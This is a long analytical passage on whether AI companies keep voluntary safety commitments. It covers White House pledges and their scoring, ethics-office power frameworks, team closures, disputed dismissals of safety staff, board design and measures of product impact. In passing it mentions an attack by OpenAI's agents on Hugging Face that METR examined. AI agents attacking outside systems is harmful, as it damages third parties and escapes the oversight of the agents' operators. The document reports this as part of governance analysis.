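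The wording of some commitments limited what they required. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's July text, restricted any commitment that mentioned particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could therefore have sold models no more powerful than that frontier without testing them and still have kept its commitments. When eight more companies signed in September, the administration made each company's own most advanced model the point of comparison, which brought in developers that were behind the industry leaders.

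Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on research into social risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company scored one point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. The researchers used only information available by the end of 2024.

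The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13%, or four points. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights. They had promised to protect the weights from theft with cybersecurity, limits on staff access and programmes to detect insider threats. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

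The study can't establish that companies skipped the most expensive commitment, because a zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves, and they had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some signatories also did little model development, so they had few weights to protect.

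High scores are limited evidence too. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports because they wanted companies to control their own scores through their disclosures. This is fair to the companies, but it also meant Fortune's report about OpenAI's computing power could not lower OpenAI's score. Yes-or-no scoring also gives a thorough programme and a barely adequate one the same mark.

A company could earn several points without changing any product, by supporting training for students and workers or by helping the public to understand AI, both of which can be ordinary CSR projects. The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, and many would have tested their best models anyway. It is a useful record of what companies could document, but it measures disclosure more than what they gave up to keep their commitments.

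The 2023 commitments had no system for monitoring whether companies kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success precisely, fit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report six months later.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The next major White House agreement repeated some of these weaknesses. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which many reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the six top scorers on the 2023 commitments, were not on the list.

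The companies agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

- **Internal controls:** the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not break into other systems.
- **An internal audit team:** separate staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
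- **An external auditor or evaluator:** someone independent of the company assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee:** independent directors receive reports from all three groups and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The agreement leaves open turning these measures into law later but creates no legal duties now. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

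The signatures are very little evidence that the companies would keep their commitments when doing so hurt their business. Signing took an afternoon, brought favourable publicity, and may have helped the companies avoid stricter rules. Several already had much of what the agreement describes; OpenAI, for example, had internal safety advisers and a board committee. The external audit is the most demanding part, because an independent auditor might find something that the company would prefer not to fix. But none of the four points, as Mascellino describes them, sets a deadline, requires a company to publish an audit, or specifies which findings should stop a release.

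The signatories described the agreement modestly. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same. Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, Londoño (2026) considers the agreement a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

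Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His objection fits the record of earlier promises better than Sacks's confidence does. Still, a voluntary agreement can be useful if a later law adopts its standards, or if a court treats a company's public commitment as a factual claim about its conduct.

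Companies have continued to make pledges. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the principles as commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI. It is too early to say whether they will require the signatories to give anything up.

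### When changing a promise is responsible

A company that never revised its commitments would eventually follow bad rules. AI has changed so much since 2023 that some tests written then are now too easy to be informative, and some dangers that worried researchers then may have turned out to be less urgent than others. Punishing every change would also encourage companies to promise less. A lawyer who saw critics attack Anthropic for weakening a detailed policy might reasonably advise another company not to publish one.

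A company that changes a promise should be judged by whether it has learned something it could not have known when it made the promise. Anthropic learned from experience that danger thresholds are hard to measure, which counts as new information. But it already had competitors in 2023, and an unconditional promise to pause meant something then only because of them. Google can fairly say that the international situation was worse in 2025 than in 2018, but armed states were already rivals in 2018.

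What replaces the old rule also matters. A company that finds a safeguard doesn't work can adopt another that restricts it about as much. Google replaced a ban with a promise of oversight, which can allow projects the ban would have forbidden. The public may learn more from Anthropic's new risk reports than it knew before, but publishing them doesn't restrict the company as a pause would.

The direction of a company's changes over several years also helps show why it made them. If a company revises its rules in response to new facts, some revisions should make the rules stricter even when the company would prefer otherwise. OpenAI's August measures, for example, extended its monitoring to work that its earlier rules had not covered. If a company only ever removes commitments that have become burdensome, new information is unlikely to explain all of its revisions.

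The companies also differed in how open they were about the changes. Anthropic published its new policy and argued for it, so critics could compare the two versions and object, and employees and customers could decide whether they still trusted the company. OpenAI never announced a change to its promise of computing power, and described a broader commitment as if it had been the original one. This makes it difficult for its employees and customers to know that the promise changed.

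Companies can also state in advance when they would relax a commitment. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. This promise is weaker than an unconditional one, but more honest if the company would never have paused alone. The drawback is that each developer can wait for another to lower its safeguards first.

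Outsiders can test Anthropic's explanation. If the trouble with pausing was that competitors would not, then Anthropic should accept a pause that binds them as well. Amodei has been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, and in September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that month to test advanced models before release. Supporting such plans commits a company to little while they remain under discussion. Agreeing to a joint limit just as its own next model was ready to overtake the others would be much better evidence of commitment.

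## How to tell whether an ethics office has power

A company is more likely to keep a costly promise if someone inside it can insist on it. Outsiders seldom see the internal arguments over such promises, so they need other ways to judge whether ethics staff could win one. Biddle and colleagues offer a framework for people who neither work at an AI company nor know the technology well. It includes a theory of what gives part of an organisation power, a set of questions for the company, and a rule for interpreting its answers or its failure to answer.

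### What gives a unit power

Power here means the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise have done. Biddle and colleagues look for it in a company's structure and not in the personalities of its staff, because a forceful ethicist in a badly placed office may achieve very little. Their theory comes from a 1971 paper by David Hickson and four other organisation researchers, who argued that a unit has power when other units depend on what it does. It must meet three conditions:

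- **It copes with uncertainty.** The unit deals with something unpredictable that would otherwise cause trouble for the rest of the company.
- **It is hard to replace.** Neither another department nor a contractor could easily do the same work.
- **It is central.** Its work connects with that of many other units, and the company's main business would soon suffer if it stopped.

A legal department often meets all three conditions. Product managers can't tell whether a feature breaks the law, few people outside the legal department can, and a launch may need a lawyer's approval. This helps explain why ethics staff found that one lawyer's opinion could override unwilling executives.

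An ethics office could gain power in the same way. Its staff could predict how users and regulators will react to a system, an uncertainty that affects the whole company. They would be hard to replace if they understood both ethics and machine learning and could work with engineers who are in a hurry. The office would be central if products needed its approval or its staff worked inside the development teams.

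Biddle and colleagues write that a unit has power if it meets each condition even slightly, but also that removing a powerful unit would significantly disrupt the organisation. These standards can conflict, since an office that improves one product a year might meet the first but not the second. Asking how much power an office has is therefore more useful than asking whether it has any.

The theory suggests that powerful ethics offices will be rare, because a company comes to depend on one only under pressure that the office is best placed to handle. Customers can apply this pressure, but they have trouble finding out what the company does. Investors and engineers who are hard to replace can threaten to leave. Governments can pass laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires checks on high-risk systems before they go on sale, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026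 that the EU had postponed the Act's requirements for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Which questions to ask

Biddle and colleagues sort their questions into three groups. The table gives some of the most telling ones.

| What to find out | Questions |
|---|---|
| Is it a genuine ethics office? | Does it set specific requirements for other teams, such as ruling out a data source or a use? Can employees report problems to it in confidence? |
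| Does it have power? | Which projects need its approval? Can it refuse, and has it ever done so? Do other teams consistently follow its rules? |
| Can it monitor others, and can others monitor it? | How do its budget and staff compare with those of the development teams? Who can dismiss its members, and for what reasons? Can employees criticise the company freely? |

The best single test of an ethics office's power is whether it can refuse approval and ever has. A dated record of refusals is much better evidence than an unused right to refuse. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does fairly well on this test, since its chair testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Microsoft's published totals of its AI reviews do not show whether reviewers can refuse approval or ever have.

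If an ethics office has no refusals on record, product teams may know what it would reject and fix it beforehand, or the office may approve everything. An investigator could distinguish the two by comparing what teams first submitted with what the office eventually approved.

The questions about monitoring help to find offices that have some power but too few people, or that nobody monitors. They do not test whether an office is symbolic. An investigator can ask the company all these questions directly, read internal documents, observe meetings, or ask the company to keep one of its promises and see what happens.

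Biddle and colleagues describe the questions as a starting point rather than a research instrument. They give no weights or passing score, and their only detailed example is Google's 2019 council. Two careful investigators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same office.

### When a company does not answer

Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics office takes on an obligation to answer serious questions about it. Detailed and favourable answers give good reason to think the office is real. If the company can't or won't answer, there is good reason to think the office is ethics washing, though further evidence could overturn that conclusion.

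A company's failure to answer detailed questions is weaker evidence that its ethics office is symbolic if companies with real offices often don't answer either. Suppose half of all advertised offices are symbolic, and 90% of companies with symbolic offices don't answer. If 20% of companies with real offices don't answer either, getting no answer raises the chance that an office is symbolic from 50% to 82%. If 70% don't, because their lawyers advise against it or their staff are busy, the chance rises only to 56%. Nobody has measured these rates, but one of the companies in the study by Wang, Datta and Dickerson was doing substantial work that it was afraid to discuss, so some companies with real offices probably stay silent.

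The rule may also give good answers too much weight, since a large company can pay people to write thoughtful replies. Its answers are more credible if internal records support them, or if product managers, asked separately, describe the office the same way.

If a company has made no public claims about its ethics office, its silence is not clear evidence either way. A Forbes article of March 2019, quoted by Currier (2019), reported that the ethics board set up when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 was still a mystery. The board might have been stopping dangerous projects, or it might never have met. Google's silence counted against the company only to the extent that it had used the board to reassure people.

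### Google's advisory council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced eight outside experts, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. The council was to meet four times that year and consider subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) also lists military work and the use of AI by authoritarian states among the council's concerns.

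The council collapsed because of its membership. By 1 April almost a thousand Google employees, academics and other technology workers had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* (2019). Many objected to Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a drone company. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned within days. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. Walker added a note that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

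Biddle and colleagues focus instead on the council's lack of power, which choosing eight uncontroversial members would not have fixed. The members were unpaid outsiders, and Google's developers were free to ignore their recommendations. Strategic Finance's *The “Don’t Be Evil” Company* quotes Piper, who called a seat on the council "an unpaid, toothless position". She doubted that anyone could understand Google's AI work in four meetings. The council would not have reduced uncertainty for any other unit, and no product would have needed its approval.

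This judgement is convincing, but it concerns the council's design, because the council never met. A critical public report might have embarrassed Google into changing something. Walker had described the council as a complement to Google's internal governance, so its weakness is not evidence that Google's internal reviewers were weak. The council barely fits Biddle and colleagues' definition of an ethics office as part of the organisation.

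Piper, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), suggested that a better board would meet more often and publish specific recommendations, and that Google would explain whether it had followed them and why. The advice still wouldn't bind Google, but outsiders could count how often it had an effect.

### Closures at Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

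If a company can close its ethics office without much disruption, the office was probably not central. Biddle and colleagues suggest this removal test in a footnote about technology companies that advertised and then eliminated such offices. We can apply it to several well-known closures.

| Unit | Closed | Company's explanation | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's machine learning ethics team | November 2022 | Cost cuts across the company | No named successor |
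| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | December 2022 | Not the best structure for getting outside views | Twitter promised to consult in other ways |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team | March 2023 | Job cuts across the company | Office of Responsible AI and product teams |
| Meta's Responsible AI team | November 2023 | Bringing staff closer to core products | Mostly the generative AI product group |
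| OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 | Integrating the work across its research | Other research teams |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | The team's head had left | Other teams |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | February 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |

Twitter is the clearest case of an outright closure. Soon after Elon Musk bought the company, he laid off about half its employees, including nearly all of the machine learning ethics team. A month later, Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, an advisory group of about 100 outside organisations. Twitter continued to operate without either, so both fail the removal test.

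Twitter's ethics team helped to change how the company cropped photographs. In 2020 users complained that the automatic cropping software preferred white faces. The team tested the software and reported in 2021 that it favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter stopped automatically cropping ordinary photographs in its phone apps. An ethics office can therefore influence a product even if the company barely notices when the office is gone.

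Ethics staff are especially likely to fail the removal test because part of their job can be to slow the company down. If a company closes an office that often delayed launches, its products will come out faster. Users may suffer months later, and nobody may connect their problems with the closure. The test is therefore a better measure of how easily a company could remove an office than of what the office achieved. That is still useful to know, because executives can more safely ignore staff they can do without.

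Microsoft closed its ethics and society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft then laid off the remaining members. The company said it had been adding people to responsible AI work in the office and in product teams.

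The eliminated team had shown designers how to apply those rules. Former members told Platformer they had warned that an image generator for Microsoft's Bing search engine could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. They said Microsoft tested it publicly without adopting their suggestions. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch in response to the concerns. In the theory's terms, Microsoft considered the team replaceable. Microsoft's later reviews show that ethics work continued on a large scale, but they don't show whether anyone took over helping designers.

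Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most members into its generative AI product group. It had broken up another team, Responsible Innovation, in September 2022, saying that most of its members would do similar work elsewhere. Moving staff into product teams can look like closure even if it gives them more influence. They may hear about a project before engineers have chosen the data. Biddle and colleagues mention placing ethicists in development teams as one way to make an ethics office central. Business Insider had reported that Meta's Responsible AI team had little autonomy, so its members may have had little influence to lose.

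Placing an ethicist inside a product team is risky because the ethicist usually answers to someone who has a launch date to meet. It therefore matters who decides the ethicist's pay and promotion, and whether the ethicist can take an objection to someone outside the product group. Meta did not settle either question in its announcement.

The teams that OpenAI closed mainly did research or gave advice. OpenAI kept its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee, which have formal roles in releases. It dissolved one of the closed teams, Superalignment, after both its leaders left. Another, AGI Readiness, had advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the world were for highly capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, said he wanted to do policy research outside the industry. A third, Mission Alignment, had only six or seven members.

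Each of these closures has a plausible innocent explanation, and the dispersed researchers may continue the same work. But repeated reorganisations make it less likely that a team will last long enough to become hard to replace. OpenAI announced Superalignment as a four-year programme, and it lasted ten months.

### What disputed dismissals reveal about protection

An office can have formal power that its members are afraid to use. Disputed dismissals are one of the few ways outsiders hear how a company treats staff who disagree with it. These accounts are hard to judge, because employers often can't discuss individual employees and dismissed staff have their own reputations to defend.

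Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. In late 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research and the authors had not allowed enough time for internal review. Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her.

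Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She linked her dismissal to her complaints about discrimination and about Gebru's removal.

Google's account of Mitchell's conduct could be accurate even if her criticism influenced how severely the company punished her. Gebru's case is better evidence of the ethics team's power, because the dispute began over whether managers could stop ethics researchers from publishing an unwelcome paper. The managers could at least order the researchers to take Google's name off it. Peer review of internal papers is reasonable, but researchers need to know the rules and be able to answer the reviewers.

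In May 2021 Google said it planned to double its AI ethics research staff to 200, but a larger team is not necessarily one in which people can disagree safely. After Google's advisory council failed in 2019, Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington suggested in MIT Technology Review that the company empower its own employees who stood with vulnerable groups. Events over the next two years gave those employees reason to be cautious.

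OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is more recent and less clear. The Wall Street Journal first reported it on 1 October 2026, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

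The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their accounts differ because OpenAI apparently gave them different reasons:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The letter adds that staff were still writing the rules for that investigation while it was under way.
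- **Balesni** says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

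OpenAI told journalists that an investigation had found that three safety researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

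The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, particularly after a security incident. Also, 394 of OpenAI's employees had signed a petition for slower AI development without losing their jobs as a group. But two of the three researchers say the company objected to outside contact that they considered part of their work. If staff can't tell what the rules allow them to share, they may share less than they could.

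The framework points to evidence that could settle much of this without revealing private details. The Safety and Security Committee could check whether written rules existed when the three researchers acted, whether OpenAI applied them to other staff, and whether the researchers had a chance to reply, and then publish a short conclusion. METR's access will also be a useful sign, because the researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict it.

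### How a company could protect an ethics board

An ethics board can be designed so that it does not depend on the goodwill of the managers it reviews. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) identify five design choices: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources. They define an ethics board as any collective body meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, and focus on its ability to reduce large-scale risks.

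An ethics board's power depends most on its legal structure. A board made up of employees can get information easily because its members know whom to ask, but senior managers can disband it, and its members have little protection if they recommend something unpopular. An external board is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding. Even then, the board can't physically stop a launch, but a company that ignores its decision breaks the contract and may have to pay damages.

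Schuett and colleagues found only one board with binding powers in practice, Meta's Oversight Board. Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. This makes it harder for Meta to punish a decision by withholding money. But the board's binding decisions concern what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, so it is not a model for a board that can halt an AI release.

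Membership rules offer further protection. A company could require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, to remove a member. It could also forbid removing members because of the substance of their decisions. The board could choose new members itself, since a company that appoints them can gradually change the board's direction. Meeting rules also matter, because a board that needs the company's permission to call an emergency meeting may be unable to act before a launch.

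A strong board can also make things worse if other teams expect it to catch every danger and check their own work less carefully. Schuett and colleagues therefore treat a board as an additional layer of defence, not a replacement for risk managers and internal auditors. They expect many companies to resist giving a board binding powers because it would take power from management. Their paper sets out options and arguments but does not compare the safety records of companies with different boards.

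### Power without good results, and influence without power

Biddle and colleagues describe three sorts of office that have power but can still be part of ethics washing. One is the under-resourced office, which does good work on too little of the company. For example, an office might have the power to block any product but only enough staff to examine 50 of the 400 that the company launches in a year, so the other 350 reach the public without a review.

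A selectively committed office follows its principles until they become inconvenient. It might require a review of every model but allow an exception when a deadline is close. The people who grant the exception may believe that the model is safe. An investigator who looks only at completed reviews would miss these exceptions, so the list of exceptions is as important as the list of refusals.

A co-opted office uses its power to help with misconduct. It might require researchers to get consent from the people they study but conceal a scandal that would cost the company money. Meta's chief ethicist approved the company's chatbot rules, which raises a milder version of this concern, though no public evidence shows that anyone pressured the ethicist.

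These cases show a weakness in the claim that an ethics office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power. Other units have to take account of an office that has power, but they don't necessarily behave better as a result. The questions about monitoring partly address this, but Biddle and colleagues admit that they have developed that group of questions the least.

They also accept that an office without power may do some good, for instance by putting up posters that make a researcher think about a risk. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, is a stronger example. Its outside ethics board usually held two formal meetings a year and could not bind the company. In 2019 the board advised against using facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it at that time. Under the theory, the board would count as weak, yet it influenced an important product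 decision.

The board had less success in June 2022, when Axon announced plans to put drones armed with Tasers in schools without consulting it first. Schuett and colleagues report that nine of the 11 members resigned and Axon paused the project. The members had put pressure on the company, but only by giving up their places on the board. Axon later created a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

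## Measuring whether a commitment changed product decisions

An ethics office can have real power and still make no difference to a product, because the product team might have made the same choices without it. To find out whether a commitment mattered, an investigator has to ask what the company would have released, and when, if it had never made the commitment.

Suppose a company promises to test its recruitment software for bias, and the test leads it to retrain a model it was about to sell. The retraining is an effect of the promise. If the engineers had already scheduled the retraining because customers were complaining, the company kept its promise, but the promise didn't change the model. How much a promise costs the company is a separate question from whether it changed a product. Giving up a large contract is good evidence that a company is serious, but a promise that costs little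 money can also change a product if nobody had thought about the problem before.

### Why a delay is hard to interpret

A delayed launch does not by itself show that a commitment works, because the delay may have other causes. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the MP David Reed submitted a written question about "the decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier AI model". A Foreign Office minister answered on 3 December, and neither of them mentioned why Anthropic had paused. A developer might hold back a model because of a safety rule, a government request, a shortage of computing power or an ordinary fault, so the exchange does not show whether Anthropic's safety commitments led to the pause.

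Companies also tend to have several motives at once. In interviews at 13 companies, Wang and colleagues found six kinds of reason for giving responsible AI more resources: outside pressure from journalists and customers, regulation, the company's organisation and funding, business success, its culture and particular employees, and how easy the work is. One participant said that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies". A company that makes a fix a month after publishing its principles may therefore be responding more to a rival's scandal than to the principles.

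The most useful evidence is a dated record of what the product team intended before the review began. If the March plan for a chatbot included romantic role play for all ages, reviewers objected in April, and the May release left it out, the objection probably caused the change, though the team might have changed its mind anyway. Asking people afterwards is less reliable, since a product manager may honestly believe they had planned the safer version all along.

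Comparisons help when there are enough products. A company that reviews every product with a risk score of 70 or more could compare products that scored 70 or 71 with those that scored 68 or 69. The two groups should be much alike except that one had a review. The company could also review a random half of its medium-risk products, which normally get no review, and count the changes in both halves. Outsiders can sometimes make a rougher comparison, as the follow-up audit of facial recognition did by including two companies that the original audit had not tested. Most developers release too few advanced models for these comparisons, so the dated records matter most for those models.

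### Measures that need a company's records

A board, an auditor or a regulator with access to release records could calculate five measures. None of them requires reading executives' minds.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Review coverage | High-risk launches that had a review, divided by all high-risk launches |
| Completion before launch | Required mitigations in place on launch day, divided by all required mitigations |
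| Waiver rate | Required mitigations that someone excused, divided by all required mitigations |
| Launches delayed or cancelled | Number of launches that a review finding delayed or stopped, with the length of each delay |
| Changes beyond law and product quality | Completed mitigations that neither the law nor the product team's own aims explain, divided by all required mitigations |

Agreeing on what to count is harder than doing the calculations. "High-risk" needs a definition that the product team can't change to suit its own launch. A mitigation counts as required once a reviewer asks for it in writing, and as complete only once someone has checked that it works in the version users will get. Promising to add it in the next release counts as waiving it for users of the current one.

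Published totals rarely allow these calculations. For example, Microsoft reported nearly 2,500 reviews in a year, but to calculate a coverage rate, a reader would also need to know how many launches should have had a review.

Coverage and completion show whether the company followed its own procedure, which it could do perfectly without changing any decision. Only the last two measures come close to showing whether decisions would have been different without the commitment. They also depend most on judgement, because somebody has to decide why a launch slipped or why a team made a change.

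### An invented example

In an invented example, a company launches 50 high-risk products in one year and reviews 40 of them, so its review coverage is 80%. The reviewers require 60 mitigations. Product teams complete 45 of these before launch and executives waive the other 15, so the waiver rate is 25%.

An auditor then looks at why the teams completed the 45 mitigations. The law required 20 of them, and another 13 were changes the product teams already wanted, such as fixing a chatbot that invented facts. The auditor counts any mitigation that had both reasons only as legally required. The company seems to have made the remaining 12, or 20% of the 60, because of its commitment.

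The auditor should report a range as well as a single figure. If the records don't show whether product teams wanted six of the 13 changes, the commitment may explain 12 to 18 mitigations, which is 20% to 30%. Subtracting every legal requirement may also remove too much, because companies sometimes break the law without noticing. If product teams learned of five of the 20 legal problems only through the review, those five should be counted among its effects too.

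The figure of 12 may be too high for a different reason. A team could have made some of those changes because it feared bad press or because a large customer insisted, rather than because of the law, product quality or the commitment. The auditor should look for such reasons before crediting the commitment with the remaining changes.

The 20% is an estimate of the commitment's own effect on decisions, not of how much harm the company prevented. One of the 20 legal mitigations might have stopped a lending model from wrongly rejecting thousands of people, while one of the 12 might have added a warning that hardly anyone reads. To estimate the harm a mitigation prevented, the auditor would need to know how many people used the product and how often it harmed them with and without the change. If a fix cuts serious errors from three to one in every 10,000 users, and a million people use the product,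 about 200 fewer people experience a serious error. The company's release records contain only part of the information needed for this calculation.

The figure is also a poor measure of the company as a whole. If a firm's engineers cared so much about safety that they wanted every mitigation before a reviewer asked, the firm would score 0%, though its products might be the safest on the market. Some of those engineers may have learned to care from earlier reviews, in which case the commitment had an effect that this year's figures leave out. A low score is worrying mainly when the waiver rate is high, because then the company is dropping the changes that only its commitment would have brought about.

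### What a small number of refusals could mean

Suppose the same company's reviewers refused only one launch all year. As with an office that has no refusals on record, this could mean that they deter bad proposals or that they approve nearly everything. They may also have learned to ask only for what they expect to get, in which case the records will look excellent because they show few refusals and few waivers.

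If review deters teams from pursuing some features, early plans and messages should show it. For example, an engineer might advise a colleague to drop a feature because it would never pass review. Reviewers may also weaken their requests before submitting them, which an auditor can check by comparing their private notes with what they finally wrote to the product team. If the notes recommend delaying a launch but the official request is for a clearer label, the reviewers probably expected the product team to refuse a delay.

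Weak review is easier to test directly. An auditor could give an outside expert ten approved products, without revealing the decisions, and ask which should have had further conditions. With senior managers' permission, the auditor could also submit a fictional proposal with a serious flaw and see whether the reviewers catch it. This would cost very little compared with most audits, but reviewers might resent it, and doing it too often would waste their time.

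### What public disclosures show

Outsiders without access to release records have to rely on what companies publish. The largest collection of such material is the AI Company Data Initiative, which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents the initiative's first results, based on publicly available data from 2025. The initiative's questions draw on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.

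The companies were much more likely to describe a plan than a means of carrying it out. About 44% (roughly 1,300 companies) publicly communicated an AI strategy, and 40% reported that their board or a committee oversaw AI. Only 12.4% (roughly 370) reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Similarly, 31% claimed to have an AI training programme, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage.

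Only 13% of companies said they had aligned their strategies with a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the European Union's AI Act. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also found that companies mentioned policies, committees and high-level oversight more often than dedicated resources, ways to escalate a problem, or monitoring after release.

This looks like decoupling across a whole economy, but the data are not enough to confirm it. A company may have excellent human oversight without publishing anything about it, or publish a policy and ignore it. Most companies in the sample probably use AI rather than develop advanced models. The examples of good practice include a Brazilian bank, a cement company and several telephone companies. The sample may not be representative even of large companies, since investors who support the project can nominate companies for inclusion.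 This was the pilot year, so there are no earlier results for comparison.

Even a perfect score would not show whether the company would have made the same product decisions without the commitment. The foundation and UNESCO tell investors to look for evidence of how models are "approved, monitored, corrected and, when necessary, withdrawn". This is close to the right request because it concerns decisions. A company could answer it by publishing its waiver rate and one anonymised example of a launch that it stopped.

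The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led by Stanford researchers has produced since 2023, is one of the best-known comparisons of AI developers. The third edition, published in December 2025, gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their models, from training data to effects on users. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may be because the researchers added new questions and scored some companies for the first time.

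The index placed the leading American developers in the middle, but members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores in the study of the 2023 White House commitments. Both studies relied largely on what companies disclosed, but they covered different subjects and compared different groups of companies, so a company can do well on one and moderately on the other without having changed anything. The index measures transparency directly, which is useful to researchers and customers, but it doesn't show whether a company would release the same models if nobody were scoring it.

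### METR's access to Anthropic

An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal records could learn much more about whether a commitment changed its product decisions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit that had also examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

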